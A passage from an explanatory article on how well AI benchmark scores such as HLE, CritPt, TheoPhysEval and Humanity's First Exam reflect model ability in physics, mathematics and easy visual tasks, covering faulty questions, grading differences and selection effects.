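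Faulty questions explain only a small part of that difference. Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the challenges before anyone changed the wording, so repairing or dropping questions added only about five points. One faulty challenge required calculating the energy of a grid of interacting spins but didn't specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the answers differ by a factor of four.

Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the rest to differences in how the answers were marked. They had no access to the official answers, so their experts derived new ones. Tools may also have mattered, since Sol had them in the Yale study but Artificial Analysis runs the original test without them.

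The revised test supports the higher figure. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, and Artificial Analysis uses only the 40 that remain after removing those that seven leading models solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the 40. If it also solves the other 30, its score on the whole test would be

$$\frac{0.72 \times 40 + 30}{70} \approx 84\%$$

Anyone who checked HLE scores against the original CritPt would have been comparing one faulty measurement with another.

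For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day. One problem describes a fluid flowing over a flat plate and asks for the width of the disturbances that first form just above the plate, which requires building and running a simulation. The models could search the web, write code and work for up to eight hours on most problems.

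| Model | Solved with web search (of 50) | Solved without web search (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra had the lowest HLE score in Anthropic's table, at 57.2%, but it solved 98% of the TheoPhysEval problems for less than $3 each. The two results are compatible because the tests select questions differently. HLE kept questions that models got wrong, while Chandra and colleagues asked for hard problems but did not reject ones that models could solve. TheoPhysEval is therefore a better sample of the calculations physicists do. Astra's three-problem lead over Opus could be luck, since each model had only one run.

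The physicists first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When the contributors checked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra had been right each time. HLE's difficulty filter would have favoured problems whose solutions contained such errors. The correction was one-sided, because nobody had the same reason to recheck solutions that Astra had matched. However, the answers were numbers that a model was very unlikely to match by chance.

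Astra solved every one of these problems that any other model solved, so even a multi-model system that selected perfectly among all five models' answers would have scored 49, the same as Astra alone.

Models can solve set physics problems but cannot yet work as independent physicists. Ansari and colleagues tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, and the agents fully solved none of them. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies earlier, when a physicist has to choose a question worth asking and, if it proves too hard, find an easier one that is still interesting. In their experience, models are poor at both, though they say they have not measured this.

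### What the missing marks mean

Mathematics shows more clearly that an imperfect exam score does not mark the limit of a model's reasoning. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Kelly and colleagues cite the computer-checked proof alongside OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous mathematical problem. The highest HLE score in Anthropic's table that month was 74.2%.

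A model trying to discover a proof can fail many times, because a computer can reject the failed attempts and only one has to succeed. On HLE, by contrast, a model gives one answer to each of 2,500 questions and never learns whether it was right. Many of the questions also depend on an obscure fact that can't be worked out by reasoning.

The Yale audit suggests that faulty questions and answer keys account for many of the marks that models lose in HLE physics. The auditors looked at 98 HLE physics questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed on every attempt. They attributed 86 of the misses to a faulty question or answer key, four to the marking and eight to the model. Sol did make some clear mistakes. On an HLE physics question in a separate set of runs, it correctly found that three quantities were 48, 16 and 128. The question asked for their sum, but Sol added their reciprocals all four times.

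Removing the 86 questions judged faulty raised Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%, mostly because there were fewer questions to divide by. Sol had earned about 95 marks on the original 202 questions, and 95 marks on the remaining 116 would be 82%. The result depends almost entirely on whether the auditors were right about the 86. They were experts in the relevant fields, but they knew that a strong model had given a different answer to every question they were checking. An audit that mixed in questions Sol had answered correctly, without telling the auditors which were which, would be more convincing.

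### Easy questions

A high score on hard questions does not guarantee reliability on easy ones. Humanity's First Exam, from Google DeepMind, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The five best models get 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their average falls to 85.8% when they have to get whole families right consistently. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 92.4%. The lowest of the five scored 80.5%, and the weakest of the 12 models in Kelly and colleagues' main chart scored 18.6%.

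Some of the fall is arithmetic, because a mistake on any of a family's four prompts fails the whole family. A model that misses 4% of prompts in one pass could fail at most 16% of families, if each mistake fell in a different family. The model that scored 80.5% failed 19.5%, so it must also have answered some prompts correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. All five models can do these tasks some of the time, since they all scored 100% when one success in four attempts was enough.

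The test probably exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because its prompts were chosen from easy tasks that some model had trouble with. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they also wanted failures to be surprising. This is a milder version of HLE's difficulty filter.

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helps much less with perception than with text. Text-only HLE scores, such as those Artificial Analysis published for the original exam, don't measure this weakness. HLE-Diamond includes 272 questions with an image, but identifying a rare inscription takes different skills from counting mugs. Someone who wants a model to read forms or check photographs would learn more from testing it several times on each of a few hundred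 examples of that work than from any expert exam.
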